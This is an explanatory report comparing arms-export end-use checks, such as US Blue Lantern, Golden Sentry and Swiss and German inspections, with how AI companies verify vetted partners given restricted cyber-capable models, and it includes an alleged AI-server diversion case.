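# Verifying how vetted partners use restricted AI capabilities: lessons from arms-export end-use checks

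## What is end-use verification, and what does it have to catch?

End-use verification means checking whether a dangerous item stays with the buyer the supplier approved and is used for the agreed purpose. Governments that export weapons have done this for decades. AI companies took on a similar job when they began giving selected organizations versions of their models with some safety restrictions removed.

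Suppose the United States sells an anti-tank missile to an ally. The ally signs an agreement, the missile arrives in a sealed container, and some months later an American official visits the depot to check the serial number and the seal. Now suppose an AI company approves a penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' computer systems with their permission so that they can fix the weaknesses. The firm gets access to a model that will help write working attack code, which the public version mostly will not do. An administrator turns on this access by changing a setting, so there is no physical delivery. Both suppliers have judged that the recipient will do more good than harm, but either could turn out to be wrong later if someone else gets the missile or the password.

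AI companies accept that risk because they cannot cleanly separate the helpful capability from the harmful one. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skill that finds a software flaw for a defender also finds it for an attacker. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore blocks most cybersecurity work on the versions it sells to everyone. When it released one such model in June 2026, its head of product management for research told reporters that some legitimate security work might be blocked too, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By then, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, had begun to worry less about what a model can do and more about who is using it, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A company that takes this approach depends on knowing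 its users for much of its safety case.

### Terms from the arms trade

The end user is the party that finally holds a controlled item, and the end use is what that party does with it. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) includes the word "ultimate" in both definitions. The word matters because brokers and shippers may handle a weapon before the end user does. Diversion is the movement of an item, or of access to it, to an unapproved person or place. It can happen on the way to the buyer or years after delivery.

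An end-user certificate is a signed document in which the recipient states who will hold the item and for what purpose, and promises not to pass it on without consent. (Governments issue certificates and private buyers issue end-user "statements", but this report calls both certificates.) Domit and colleagues distinguish authenticating a certificate, which means confirming that the signature and stamp are real, from verifying it, which means finding out whether its contents are true. Both checks are needed because a real minister can sign a false statement. Domit and colleagues also report that research on diverted weapons has repeatedly found that a stamped certificate and a signed promise are not enough on their own.

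Post-shipment verification is a check after delivery, usually a visit, that the item is still with the approved end user. IANSA (2022), a network of groups working on small arms, describes its most basic form, in which the exporter only confirms that the right party received the consignment. The Small Arms Survey (2008), a research project, considers the best time to stop a diversion to be before export. But it also calls licensing alone insufficient, and it values later checks partly because their results improve the next licensing decision.

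### Purpose, transfer and security violations

American arms law usefully divides what can go wrong into three kinds of breach. Under the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, a foreign government must promise before it buys an item to use it only for the purposes for which the United States supplied it. The government must also promise not to transfer the item to anyone other than its own officers, employees or agents without the President's consent, and to protect it about as well as the US government would. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls breaches of these promises purpose, transfer and security violations, respectively, in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025).

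In a *purpose violation*, the approved user still has the item but does something unapproved with it. Such violations are hard to establish for American weapons because the permitted purposes are broad. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales and Human Rights* (2025) lists internal security, legitimate self-defense and collective measures requested by the United Nations or comparable bodies. In one case GAO reviewed, Pentagon officials reported that a foreign partner might be using an aircraft for unauthorized purposes. The State Department decided there was no violation, because the sale agreement had never clearly set out the limits.

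The AI counterpart is a vetted tester who uses the model against a stranger's server. OpenAI restricts its approved security users to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. The tester would be breaking that rule even though their name, employer and account all match the approval.

A *transfer violation* occurs when someone unapproved gets the item. GAO describes a case in which a US embassy reported that an unauthorized nonstate armed group was using US-provided vehicles, and the State Department found a violation. Lending also counts, since the statute covers a government that permits an outsider to use the item.

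For a model, the obvious transfer occurs when a security firm builds a product on its restricted access and lets customers send their own requests through it. OpenAI forbids this, along with resale. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), serving customers without explicit approval is grounds for removal. The company will approve a service in which the firm's own staff operate the model and customers receive only finished, reviewed work, without prompting the model or seeing its raw output. Providers therefore have to police the difference between selling work done with the model and selling access to it.

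A *security violation* is a failure to keep the item safe, whether or not anyone exploits the failure. GAO reports that one foreign partner kept its American fighter jets in the air force that bought them, but moved them to bases the US government had not approved and flew them from there. The State Department confirmed a security violation.

If a security firm leaves a permanent access key to a restricted AI model in a shared code folder, and a stranger finds and uses it, the result is diversion, even though the firm never chose to transfer anything. Anthropic requires approved organizations to attest that they use multi-factor login and replace their keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in its lowest tier. Whether the firm intended the transfer matters for both blame and the remedy. A careless firm may need better key management,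 while a firm that sold its access should probably lose it.

### How a user reaches a restricted model

A hosted model runs on computers that the provider or a partner cloud company controls. The user's software attaches a key, a long secret string linked to the user's account, to every request. The provider's servers check which account the key belongs to and what that account may do, run the model, and send back the answer. Some customers go through an intermediary. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners to get Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back from general release, could reach it directly through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

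A safeguard classifier is a separate automated system between the user and the model that reads requests and replies and blocks, reroutes or flags risky ones. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, a post on his German technology blog, van de Meer (2026) describes how one interrupted his coding session. He saw a notice that the safeguards had stopped the reply and that an older, weaker model was answering instead. The reason was labelled "cyber". He adds, citing Anthropic's help pages, that the classifiers examine everything the model takes in, including files and web search results. Text that the user did not type can therefore trigger a block.

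A provider can lift safeguards for a vetted partner by loosening the classifier and leaving the model unchanged, or by training a variant of the model that refuses less. OpenAI did the latter in April 2026 with a version for vetted defenders, described in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic removes all safeguards. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some refusals and blocks even on work that their tier allows, and a list of prohibited activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, applies to every tier.

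A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the provider. The provider then has no account to close, no key to cancel and no log, and a classifier operates only if the holder installs one. Handing over weights is similar to selling a missile, except that the buyer can also make copies. The cybersecurity programs of Anthropic and OpenAI keep the model hosted, and most of what follows about logs and revocation depends on that choice.

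### Where the comparison breaks down

According to DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages government-to-government arms sales, the buyer takes over responsibility for a weapon under the terms of the sale once title passes, but American officials keep a duty to help verify its use and security. Since late 1999, U.S. law has required agreements for the sale or lease of listed munitions to state that the United States keeps the right to verify credible reports of misuse. That right does not guarantee access on foreign territory. Officials at several embassies told GAO that fighting, or limits set by the host government, had kept them from visiting storage sites.

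A hosted model stays on the servers, and each use passes through them, so the provider can refuse a single request, which an exporter cannot do with a missile already in a foreign depot. But the provider does not always have a full view of how customers use the model. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider stores none of their prompts or outputs. OpenAI has also warned that when customers come through third-party platforms, it may have less direct visibility into who they are, what environment they work in and why they are asking. Anthropic requires data retention in its program but lets organizations with an existing exemption keep that exemption for internal use.

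The other big difference is that inspectors can count weapons. They can notice a missing missile, and a broken seal is a sign of possible tampering. A model's output is information, which people can copy without removing the original. If the model finds a flaw in a common program and writes code to exploit it, an employee can paste that code into an email and nothing will be missing. The provider may have a complete record of the answer it sent without knowing where the answer went next. Somebody who collects enough answers can also use them to train another model that acquires some of the first one's abilities, which is called distillation, and closing the account won't recover the answers or undo the training.

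American inspectors are best at counting exported equipment and checking that it is stored securely. GAO found in 2022 that their monitoring was not designed to detect whether the equipment was used for unauthorized purposes. An AI provider that keeps logs has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it starts with a detailed record of use but has very little control over what that use produced.

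### Verifying identity, custody and use

UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, cites an arms-control standard under which the exporter evaluates the end user, confirms delivery, and then confirms that the end user is keeping its promises. With small changes, these stages become three questions that also apply to a hosted model.

| What the supplier verifies | For a missile | For a hosted model | What remains unknown |
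|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: is this the party it claims to be? | Authenticated certificate, inquiries about the buyer | Photo identification, business registration | Whether the party will keep its word |
| Custody: does that party, and nobody else, have it now? | Serial numbers, seals, storage | Logins, keys, approved devices | What the holder has done with it; where copies of outputs are |
| Use: what is the party doing with it? | Field reports, news, intelligence | Logs, classifier flags | Whether the use was authorized; who was really at the keyboard |

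Suppliers get into trouble when they treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. Identity checks are the easiest to automate, which probably makes them the easiest to overrate. Domit and colleagues describe a known route of diversion in which senior officials provide authentic documents for a shipment they know will go elsewhere. Checking signatures can't catch this, because the documents are real. Custody checks on AI access have a similar gap, since requests from a thief with a valid key look much like requests from the firm that lost it, unless the provider also ties access to particular devices or networks.

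A provider often cannot tell from its logs whether a partner is using a capability as agreed. A request to probe a bank's login page looks the same whether or not the bank hired the tester. Anthropic asks in-house teams that apply for its offensive-testing tier to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This condition is sensible, but it relies on the partner's promise, and the approval is in the partner's files, not the provider's logs.

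### What would make a program credible

Call a trusted-access program credible if an outsider has reason to believe that serious violations would be found and acted on.

A credible end-use verification program can miss small violations. When Congress wrote the end-use monitoring requirement into the U.S. Code, it asked for "reasonable assurance" of compliance, and only "to the extent practicable". OpenAI likewise tells applicants in its form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the identity and use-case questions "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Arms law also has a workable test for which violations are serious. Under the U.S. Code, a violation is substantial if either the quantity involved or the gravity of the consequences makes it so. A single use of one stolen login against a power grid would qualify because of the gravity of its consequences.

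Once a violation is found, someone has to investigate it. In April 2022 the State Department received a report that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The Pentagon's tracking system held the missile's serial number. The case was marked closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it.

The public knows about that missile because auditors from outside the department asked for the file. This is why the definition depends on an outsider who cannot read the provider's logs and has no stake in its sales. A company might catch every abuser and still give nobody else grounds to trust its program. To an outsider, the company's assurance that it monitors its partners is about as reliable as an end-user certificate, which an interested party has signed and somebody else still has to check.

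## How do arms exporters check a buyer before and after delivery?

Exporting governments do most of their checking at a desk, before they issue a license. In a small share of cases, officials also check in person, either before the goods leave or after they arrive. In a hypothetical case, an American manufacturer wants to sell 200 automatic rifles to the interior ministry of a country outside NATO, and a freight company in a third country will handle the shipment.

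### From application to inspection

The manufacturer first has to find out which department licenses the sale. The State Department controls inherently military items, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" goods, which have both military and commercial uses. In March 2020, Commerce took over most nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms from State, which kept the fully automatic ones, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Fully automatic rifles therefore go to State, which allows only one end user per license, while Commerce may allow several.

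The ministry then signs an end-user certificate. It usually promises not to re-export the rifles to another country, but some exporters ask for more. Germany also requires buyers of its small arms outside the EU, NATO and a few equivalent countries to get its consent before passing them to another body in the same country. State buyers must promise to destroy the weapons that the new ones replace or, if they are adding to their stock, to destroy the new ones when they retire them. These terms appear in the German government's annual report on arms exports, the *Rüstungsexportbericht 2025* (2026). An exporter that may want to inspect the rifles later should get the buyer's agreement while it can still refuse the sale.

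The State Department's licensing office, the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, uses a watch list of about 295,000 entities to flag parties to a sale, including middlemen such as freight companies. In fiscal year 2025 the office reviewed 173,514 name matches, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm that summarizes its annual reports. The office began end-use checks on only about 390 authorizations or applications that year. A match may only reflect a similar name, so someone has to judge which matches matter.

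If something looks wrong, State can ask the American embassy for a pre-license check. Embassy staff might ask the ministry whether it really ordered 200 rifles, and find out whether the freight company has an office at the address it gave. These inquiries can be very effective against fake buyers. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a 2004 check on a request to send pistols to Central America found that the supposed end user was a front company set up by a gun retailer under investigation for breaking local firearms laws. State denied the license.

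State can approve the application, deny it, or return it without action if it contains errors. It can also approve with conditions, such as a shorter license or a ban on certain kinds of intermediary. After the rifles arrive, the importing government may issue a delivery verification certificate, which confirms that the shipment reached its destination but can't show where the rifles will be a year later.

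Officials may then carry out a post-shipment check, though most sales never get one. GAO explains that either department may rate the result favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Unfavorable" means that officials found facts inconsistent with the license or the regulations, and "unverified" means that they could not establish whether the party was legitimate and reliable. The meaning of a favorable result depends on whom they checked. If they visited only the freight company, they may have confirmed that it handles goods properly without learning where the rifles ended up.

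After an unfavorable result, the department can revoke the license, deny later applications, remove a party from a pending deal, add names to its watch list or refer the case to law enforcement. These measures mostly affect future shipments, since revoking a license doesn't recover any rifles the ministry has already sold.

### Blue Lantern and commercial sales

The US State Department checks commercial arms sales through a program called Blue Lantern, which began in 1990. The program had 10 staff and a budget of nearly $2 million a year, according to *Post-shipment On-site Inspections* (Bromley, Héau and Maletta, 2022), a comparison of national systems for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Embassy staff make most of the visits.

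The program's latest figures are for fiscal year 2025. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report, State began checks on more than 390 authorizations or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 a year earlier. It closed more than 350 cases and rated 27 percent of them unfavorable. The main reasons were:

- refusal to cooperate (55 cases)
- derogatory information about a foreign party, or doubts about its reliability (29)
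- failure to confirm that the party had ordered or received the goods (20)
- failure to confirm that the foreign party existed (9)
- lack of secure storage (5)

These add up to more than the number of unfavorable cases, so State probably recorded several reasons for some of them.

The 27 percent figure probably overstates the share of American arms exports that are diverted, because State picks cases that already look risky. A buyer who refuses to cooperate may be hiding a diversion or may just resent the questions. In fiscal 2024 State rated 123 of 341 closed cases unfavorable, or 36 percent, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list only four for unauthorized re-export or retransfer. The overall share was above 40 percent in fiscal 2019, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*, but the decline since then doesn't establish that buyers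 have become more honest, because the share also depends on which cases State selects.

There are far fewer checks than licenses. *Post-shipment Control Measures*, an earlier SIPRI study (Varisco, Brockmann and Robin 2020), reports 102 Blue Lantern inspections in 2019, less than half a percent of the license applications that the State Department assessed that year. This implies more than 20,000 applications. If the volume is similar now, the checks begun in fiscal 2025 cover about 2 percent of applications at most, and some of those checks took place before a license was issued.

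### Golden Sentry and government sales

Many American weapons go abroad under an agreement between two governments, without a commercial export license. The Defense Department monitors these transfers through a program called Golden Sentry, which the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) has run since 2001. Military and civilian officials in security cooperation offices at US embassies carry out the checks. They also manage arms transfers and deal with the host country's forces from day to day.

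The requirements for routine monitoring are light. Each office must check at least one American-supplied item every quarter, and its staff do this in the course of other business. On one visit that GAO auditors joined, officials saw American helicopters undergoing maintenance and afterwards filled in a monitoring report. Such visits can still reveal problems. One official noticed markings on American-supplied vehicles suggesting that the host country had given them to a unit the United States had not approved.

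Enhanced monitoring applies to more sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices. Every year, officials must assess the storage site's physical security and check the inventory by serial number. GAO reports that one such count revealed that some night-vision devices were missing. Since 2022, the rules have also let a partner in a war zone count its own stock and report the result, which makes the checks somewhat less independent in places where American officials cannot travel.

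The U.S. Code specifically requires end-use verification for arms that incorporate sensitive technology, are particularly vulnerable to diversion, or could have significant consequences if diverted. It also requires the President to prevent the technology inside a weapon from being diverted "through reverse engineering or other means". Counting serial numbers is poorly suited to that task, because a buyer can take a missile apart, learn from it and put it back in its container. An inspector would have little evidence of this beyond broken seals.

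When monitoring finds a possible violation, the embassy office must report it to the State Department, which investigates. The penalty can be much heavier than in a commercial case. If the President or Congress determines that a government has substantially violated its agreement, that government loses eligibility for further transfers. It stays ineligible until the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts the government's assurances that it won't happen again.

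### Commerce and the blocked inspection

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses dual-use goods, from machine tools to advanced chips, and conducts far more checks than the State Department. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers, specialists the bureau stations at embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 percent of them.

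The bureau processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025. The checks equal roughly 6 percent of that number, but this probably overstates the coverage because many dual-use goods need no license for most destinations, and the bureau can check those shipments too.

None of these officers can enter a foreign factory without the host government's permission, so a government could shield a company by never arranging the visit. In October 2022 Commerce adopted a policy that set deadlines for these checks. If the host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after the request, the bureau begins the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. American suppliers can still ship to a company on that list, but they can't use license exceptions, and they must get a signed statement from the buyer about the end use before shipping goods that need no license. After another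 60 days without a check, the bureau begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Once the company is on that list, suppliers need a license for the goods its listing covers, and Commerce often refuses to grant one.

Under this policy, the company suffers when its government refuses to let inspectors in. That may be unfair to a company with nothing to hide, but it gives the company a strong reason to press its officials to allow the inspection.

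The most important test was China, where the authorities had been delaying checks. Commerce added 31 Chinese entities to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. By December 2022 it had completed enough checks to remove about 25 Chinese entities, and it removed another 27 in August 2023. Russia did not cooperate, and Commerce moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List. The timing in China is good evidence that the threat reopened access, but it is little evidence of what Chinese buyers did with the goods between visits, since a company gets off the list by satisfying inspectors on a particular day.

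Commerce also has a "validated end user" program, which resembles a trusted-access program. The US government vets a foreign company once, and the company can then receive certain goods without an individual license for each shipment. In return, it agrees to reporting duties and on-site reviews. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security revoked such authorizations in China, and Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip plants there now need licenses for equipment they used to receive without one. The bureau said it was closing a loophole. A vetted user can therefore lose its status because the supplier changes its policy, even if no inspector has found a violation.

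### The European right to inspect

European exporters started inspections later and do them on a much smaller scale. Bromley and colleagues found that by 2022 at least 13 states, including the United States, had carried out an inspection after delivery or set up the legal means to do so. Six of them concentrate on particular weapons and riskier buyers. Sweden, for instance, chose five categories of light weapons and exempted 39 partner countries. Another six have carried out only a few inspections.

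The importing state has to consent twice, first by accepting a clause, usually in the end-user certificate, that allows a later inspection, and then by letting the inspectors in. Buyers have balked at both steps. South Africa rewrote its clause in 2020 after some customers refused to accept inspections and its own defense companies lobbied for a change. A small exporter that insists on inspections risks losing the sale to a competitor that doesn't require them.

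Switzerland began inspecting exported weapons after delivery because they kept turning up in countries it had not sold them to. Varisco and colleagues trace the policy to 2005, when Swiss howitzers sold to the United Arab Emirates surfaced in Morocco. The Swiss government began adding an inspection clause to certificates the next year but did not use it. Swiss ammunition sold to Qatar appeared in Libya in 2011, and hand grenades sold to the Emirates appeared in Syria in 2012. Switzerland strengthened the legal basis for inspections and made its first visit, to the Emirates, that year.

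The Swiss clause covers finished war materiel that goes to state bodies such as armies, police forces and intelligence services. It excludes ammunition, which the buyer is expected to use up. This is a real gap, because grenades and ammunition were involved in two of the three scandals that led to the policy. Officials use a confidential matrix that ranks countries by risk to choose where to inspect. An inspection takes six to nine months, mostly because officials have to find the right counterpart abroad and agree on the logistics.

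Switzerland had made 65 inspections in 40 countries by the end of 2024, according to *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025), a report by SECO, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat, which runs the program. In 2024, its officials went to Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India, and Swiss exporters filed 2,013 applications.

Serious refusals were rare in the Swiss inspection program's first eight years. In February 2025, however, Jordan did not let a Swiss team see certain weapons, and the team found no trace of some others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. The inspectors did not establish where the missing weapons had gone. The Swiss parliament voted to stop requiring every buyer to promise not to re-export weapons, which would also remove the right to inspect where a buyer has made no such promise. Opponents collected 75,000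 signatures to force a popular vote on the change.

Germany borrowed heavily from the Swiss model. It announced inspections in 2015, after German G36 assault rifles reached unauthorized users in Mexico and Libya. The first inspection took place in India in 2017. Germany's inspection clause covers small arms and light weapons, along with pistols, revolvers and sniper rifles, exported to state buyers outside the EU, NATO and the few countries it treats as equivalent. The German government reports that its inspectors visited Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil in 2025. If a buyer breaks its promises or refuses an inspection it agreed to, Germany normally stops further deliveries until the buyer corrects the problem.

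Two officials from Germany's export control office visit the buyer with a German diplomat, usually two or three years after delivery. They check every serial number, or a sample if there are many weapons, and sometimes have a few weapons taken apart. Germany must give notice of the time and place, and the host has to agree to both, according to the Belgian peace research institute GRIP (2021). Checking serial numbers stops the host from substituting similar borrowed rifles, but the advance notice would give a host that had lent its rifles to a militia time to collect them.

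Germany's first nine inspections, made between 2017 and 2020, found no violations. Because there were so few visits and all were announced, this is weak evidence that German small arms stay where Germany sends them. It is better evidence that buyers will accept inspections, which was uncertain beforehand. German officials also found the process quicker and easier in countries where the Swiss had already made inspections.

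The exemption for allies is harder to defend. FAS obtained a list of 191 unfavorable Blue Lantern results from fiscal years 2002 to 2004, and 34 of them involved NATO members, Australia, Japan or New Zealand. Earlier State Department reports suggest that many such cases concerned middlemen in allied countries who might have been passing goods on elsewhere. Exempting allies may save an exporter the effort of checking reliable armies, but it may also let these middlemen go unchecked.

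Some governments have decided that inspections aren't worth the money, because a buyer can pass one and sell the weapons a week later. Bromley and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest also using each visit to improve how the buyer guards its stock, since weapons are often diverted through theft and corruption. Switzerland has sometimes helped a buyer improve its storage instead of automatically refusing the next license. The prospect of a visit may also deter a buyer from selling, although the prevented sales are hard to count.

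### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

No treaty requires any of these programs. The Arms Trade Treaty, which came into force in December 2014, had 118 parties in May 2026. The United States signed but never ratified it, and has said it no longer intends to join.

Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires every party involved in a transfer to take measures to prevent diversion. The exporting state must assess the risk and consider ways to reduce it, such as a joint program with the importer. It may also examine the companies involved, ask for more documents or refuse the export. Importing, transit and exporting states must cooperate and exchange information "where appropriate and feasible". A state that detects a diversion must take appropriate measures, which can include warning other affected states and opening an investigation. States are only encouraged, not required, to report to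 one another on the measures they took.

These duties do not require an exporter to visit a buyer or an importer to admit an inspector. Varisco and colleagues point out that the treaty also does not define diversion. A working group of its members later listed consent to inspections as an optional clause for end-user certificates. The EU went further in 2025 by including inspections after delivery in its revised common rules on arms exports.

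### Identity, custody or use

The programs answer different questions about a buyer.

| Program | Run by | What it covers | What it mainly verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern | State Department | Commercial sales of military items | Identity of buyers and middlemen; custody when a check follows delivery |
| Golden Sentry, routine | Defense Department | Transfers between governments | Custody, plus any misuse an official happens to notice |
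| Golden Sentry, enhanced | Defense Department | Sensitive items within those transfers | Custody, by serial number, and storage |
| End-use checks | Commerce Department | Dual-use goods | Custody, and whether the stated use is plausible on the day |
| Swiss inspections | Economic affairs secretariat | Finished war materiel held by state bodies | Custody |
| German inspections | Export control office | Small arms and some other firearms held by state bodies outside allied countries | Custody, by serial number |

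End-use checks focus mainly on custody because an inspector can see it during a visit. An inspector who finds all 200 rifles in the ministry's armory knows who holds them, but may learn nothing about whether the police fired them at protesters the month before.

Exporters mostly learn about misuse in ways other than inspections. Spain plans to send inspectors only in exceptional cases, when information from its embassies, intelligence services or other sources already points to serious misuse or diversion. In February 2025, the US Defense Security Cooperation Agency was tracking more than 150 possible violations of all kinds. The Government Accountability Office found that agency or State Department staff had learned of 12 of them from the news or social media, and that the foreign partner had reported itself in 15 cases.

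## How have arms-export checks failed?

Arms-export checks have failed in five main ways. Officials did not examine how the buyer used the item, could not reach the item, inspected fakes, arrived after the item had been moved, or learned of a violation and did little about it. Some cases involve more than one of these failures.

### Checks that did not cover use

In 2022, GAO reviewed American aid to Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador and found that Golden Sentry was not designed to detect equipment being used for unauthorized purposes. For example, the United States had given Guatemala's security forces armored jeeps to fight drug trafficking. In August 2018, some of those jeeps drove past the American embassy and the offices of a UN-backed anticorruption commission on the day Guatemala's president announced that he would not renew the commission's mandate. Every jeep could still have passed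 a custody check that evening, because such a check only confirms who holds the equipment.

In 2022, GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether its Golden Sentry program provides reasonable assurance about how recipients use equipment, and plan how to fix any deficiencies. Almost two years later, Pentagon officials said they were working with the State Department on a study of the program.

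In 2023 the State Department set up a separate process for reports that foreign forces may have harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials first determine whether an American weapon was involved, then assess the policy consequences, including possible violations, and decide how to respond. This process does examine how weapons are used, but it starts only after somebody reports harm to civilians, so it can't find unreported misuse or misuse that harms no civilians.

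### Inspectors who could not get in

Ukraine is the largest test of how arms-export checks work when inspectors cannot travel. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of missiles and night-vision devices that require enhanced monitoring, which includes annual counts. Much of this equipment went to units near the front, where American officials could not safely go.

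In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, these counts were overdue for about $1 billion of the roughly $1.7 billion worth of equipment that required them, or 59 percent by value. An overdue count means that nobody recorded seeing the item in time. It does not show that the item is missing, though some news coverage treated it that way. The inspector general did not try to establish whether anyone had diverted the equipment, so the report is strong evidence that the monitoring fell behind but provides very little evidence about whether any was stolen.

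The Pentagon's main remedy was the 2022 rule change that lets partners in war zones report their own counts. DSCA intended these reports to complement visits by American officials. Where officials cannot visit, the recipient's report is the only evidence, so the check becomes similar to a second end-user certificate.

A partner that depends on further deliveries has a reason to keep careful records, but also a reason not to report embarrassing losses. American monitoring officials told GAO that some partners are more willing or able than others to report on themselves. Combat makes these reports harder to judge, since a missile that a soldier fired and one that he sold are both missing from the inventory. State Department officials disagreed about which losses partners should report. They did not expect a report on every combat loss, but one said that a loss caused by the partner's carelessness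 could be a violation.

### Inspectors who looked at fakes

The most elaborate deception on record is an alleged scheme involving AI hardware. The United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips, and servers that contain them, to China. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to evade that rule. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the company's Taiwan office. Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the account that follows is the prosecutors', and no court has tested it at trial.

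The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme that depended on a false end user. A Southeast Asian company ordered servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and the company's executives prepared false records naming the company as the end user. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

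Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1". According to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), people familiar with the matter identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement, Bloomberg could not reach OBON, and as of May 2026 US authorities had not publicly accused either company.

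Super Micro's compliance staff had noticed the buyer well before the government inspected it. Super Micro earned nearly $100 million from Company-1 in the quarter that ended in June 2024. This rapid growth led it to audit the buyer and pause shipments that October, according to Bloomberg's report on the indictment. The compliance team paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold, and the $510 million surge began that month.

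Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked from inside the company to get such holds removed. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases meant to show that the buyer had enough data-center space for everything it was ordering. This suggests that the defendants knew the compliance team's question about space was a sensible one.

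In August 2025 the team ordered another audit. The defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers. According to KION, a California television station, one of the company's auditors, who should have examined the servers, was elsewhere enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for while Sun sent him photos and videos of the replicas.

An earlier review had also found nothing. In 2024, after the accounting firm Ernst & Young resigned as Super Micro's auditor, a board member examined 11 export transactions that the firm had flagged. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that the board member saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. Prosecutors say the scheme was already running by then. The review may have been accurate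 about those 11 transactions, but it was poor evidence about the rest of the company's exports.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, apparently suspicious by then, asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 several days after the August audit. In December 2025 it sent an officer to see the servers. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly unboxed some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved these onto the dummies and their packaging, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them. Sun also made false statements to the officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

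The officer's conclusion is less clear. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports, citing the indictment, that the officer did not see the real servers because they had already gone to China. The Justice Department describes the staging only as "an attempt to pass" the inspection. Neither account gives the inspection's official rating, so the officer may have recognized the fakes on the day, or investigators may have learned about them later from the camera footage. The inspection did not restore the buyer's supplies, and Commerce's hold was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026.

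Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Accounts of Chang differ. Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin wrote in October that he had not appeared in court. The charges against Liaw and Chang have not been proved.

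If the allegations are true, the case exposes a weakness in counting by serial number. A serial number sticker verifies a machine only if it can't be moved to another one. Turning on a few servers would probably have exposed the replicas, since they did not work. But a better test would not have helped in August, when the company's auditor was allegedly being entertained elsewhere, or stopped a senior executive from getting a hold lifted.

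### Weapons that moved on

Weapons can also end up with someone else after a genuine buyer has received them as agreed. Three well-documented cases involve Swiss grenades, American missiles and German rifles.

In July 2012 the Swiss newspaper *SonntagsZeitung* published a photograph of a Swiss-made hand grenade in Syria. The manufacturer had sold it to the United Arab Emirates, which had promised in writing not to re-export it. Switzerland froze export licenses for the Emirates. A joint investigation by the two governments found that the Emirates had received the grenades in 2003 and 2004 and given some of them to Jordan in 2004. Some then reached Syria from Jordan. The Swiss government learned of the broken promise about eight years after the transfer to Jordan, and only because someone had photographed a grenade whose origin experts could recognize.

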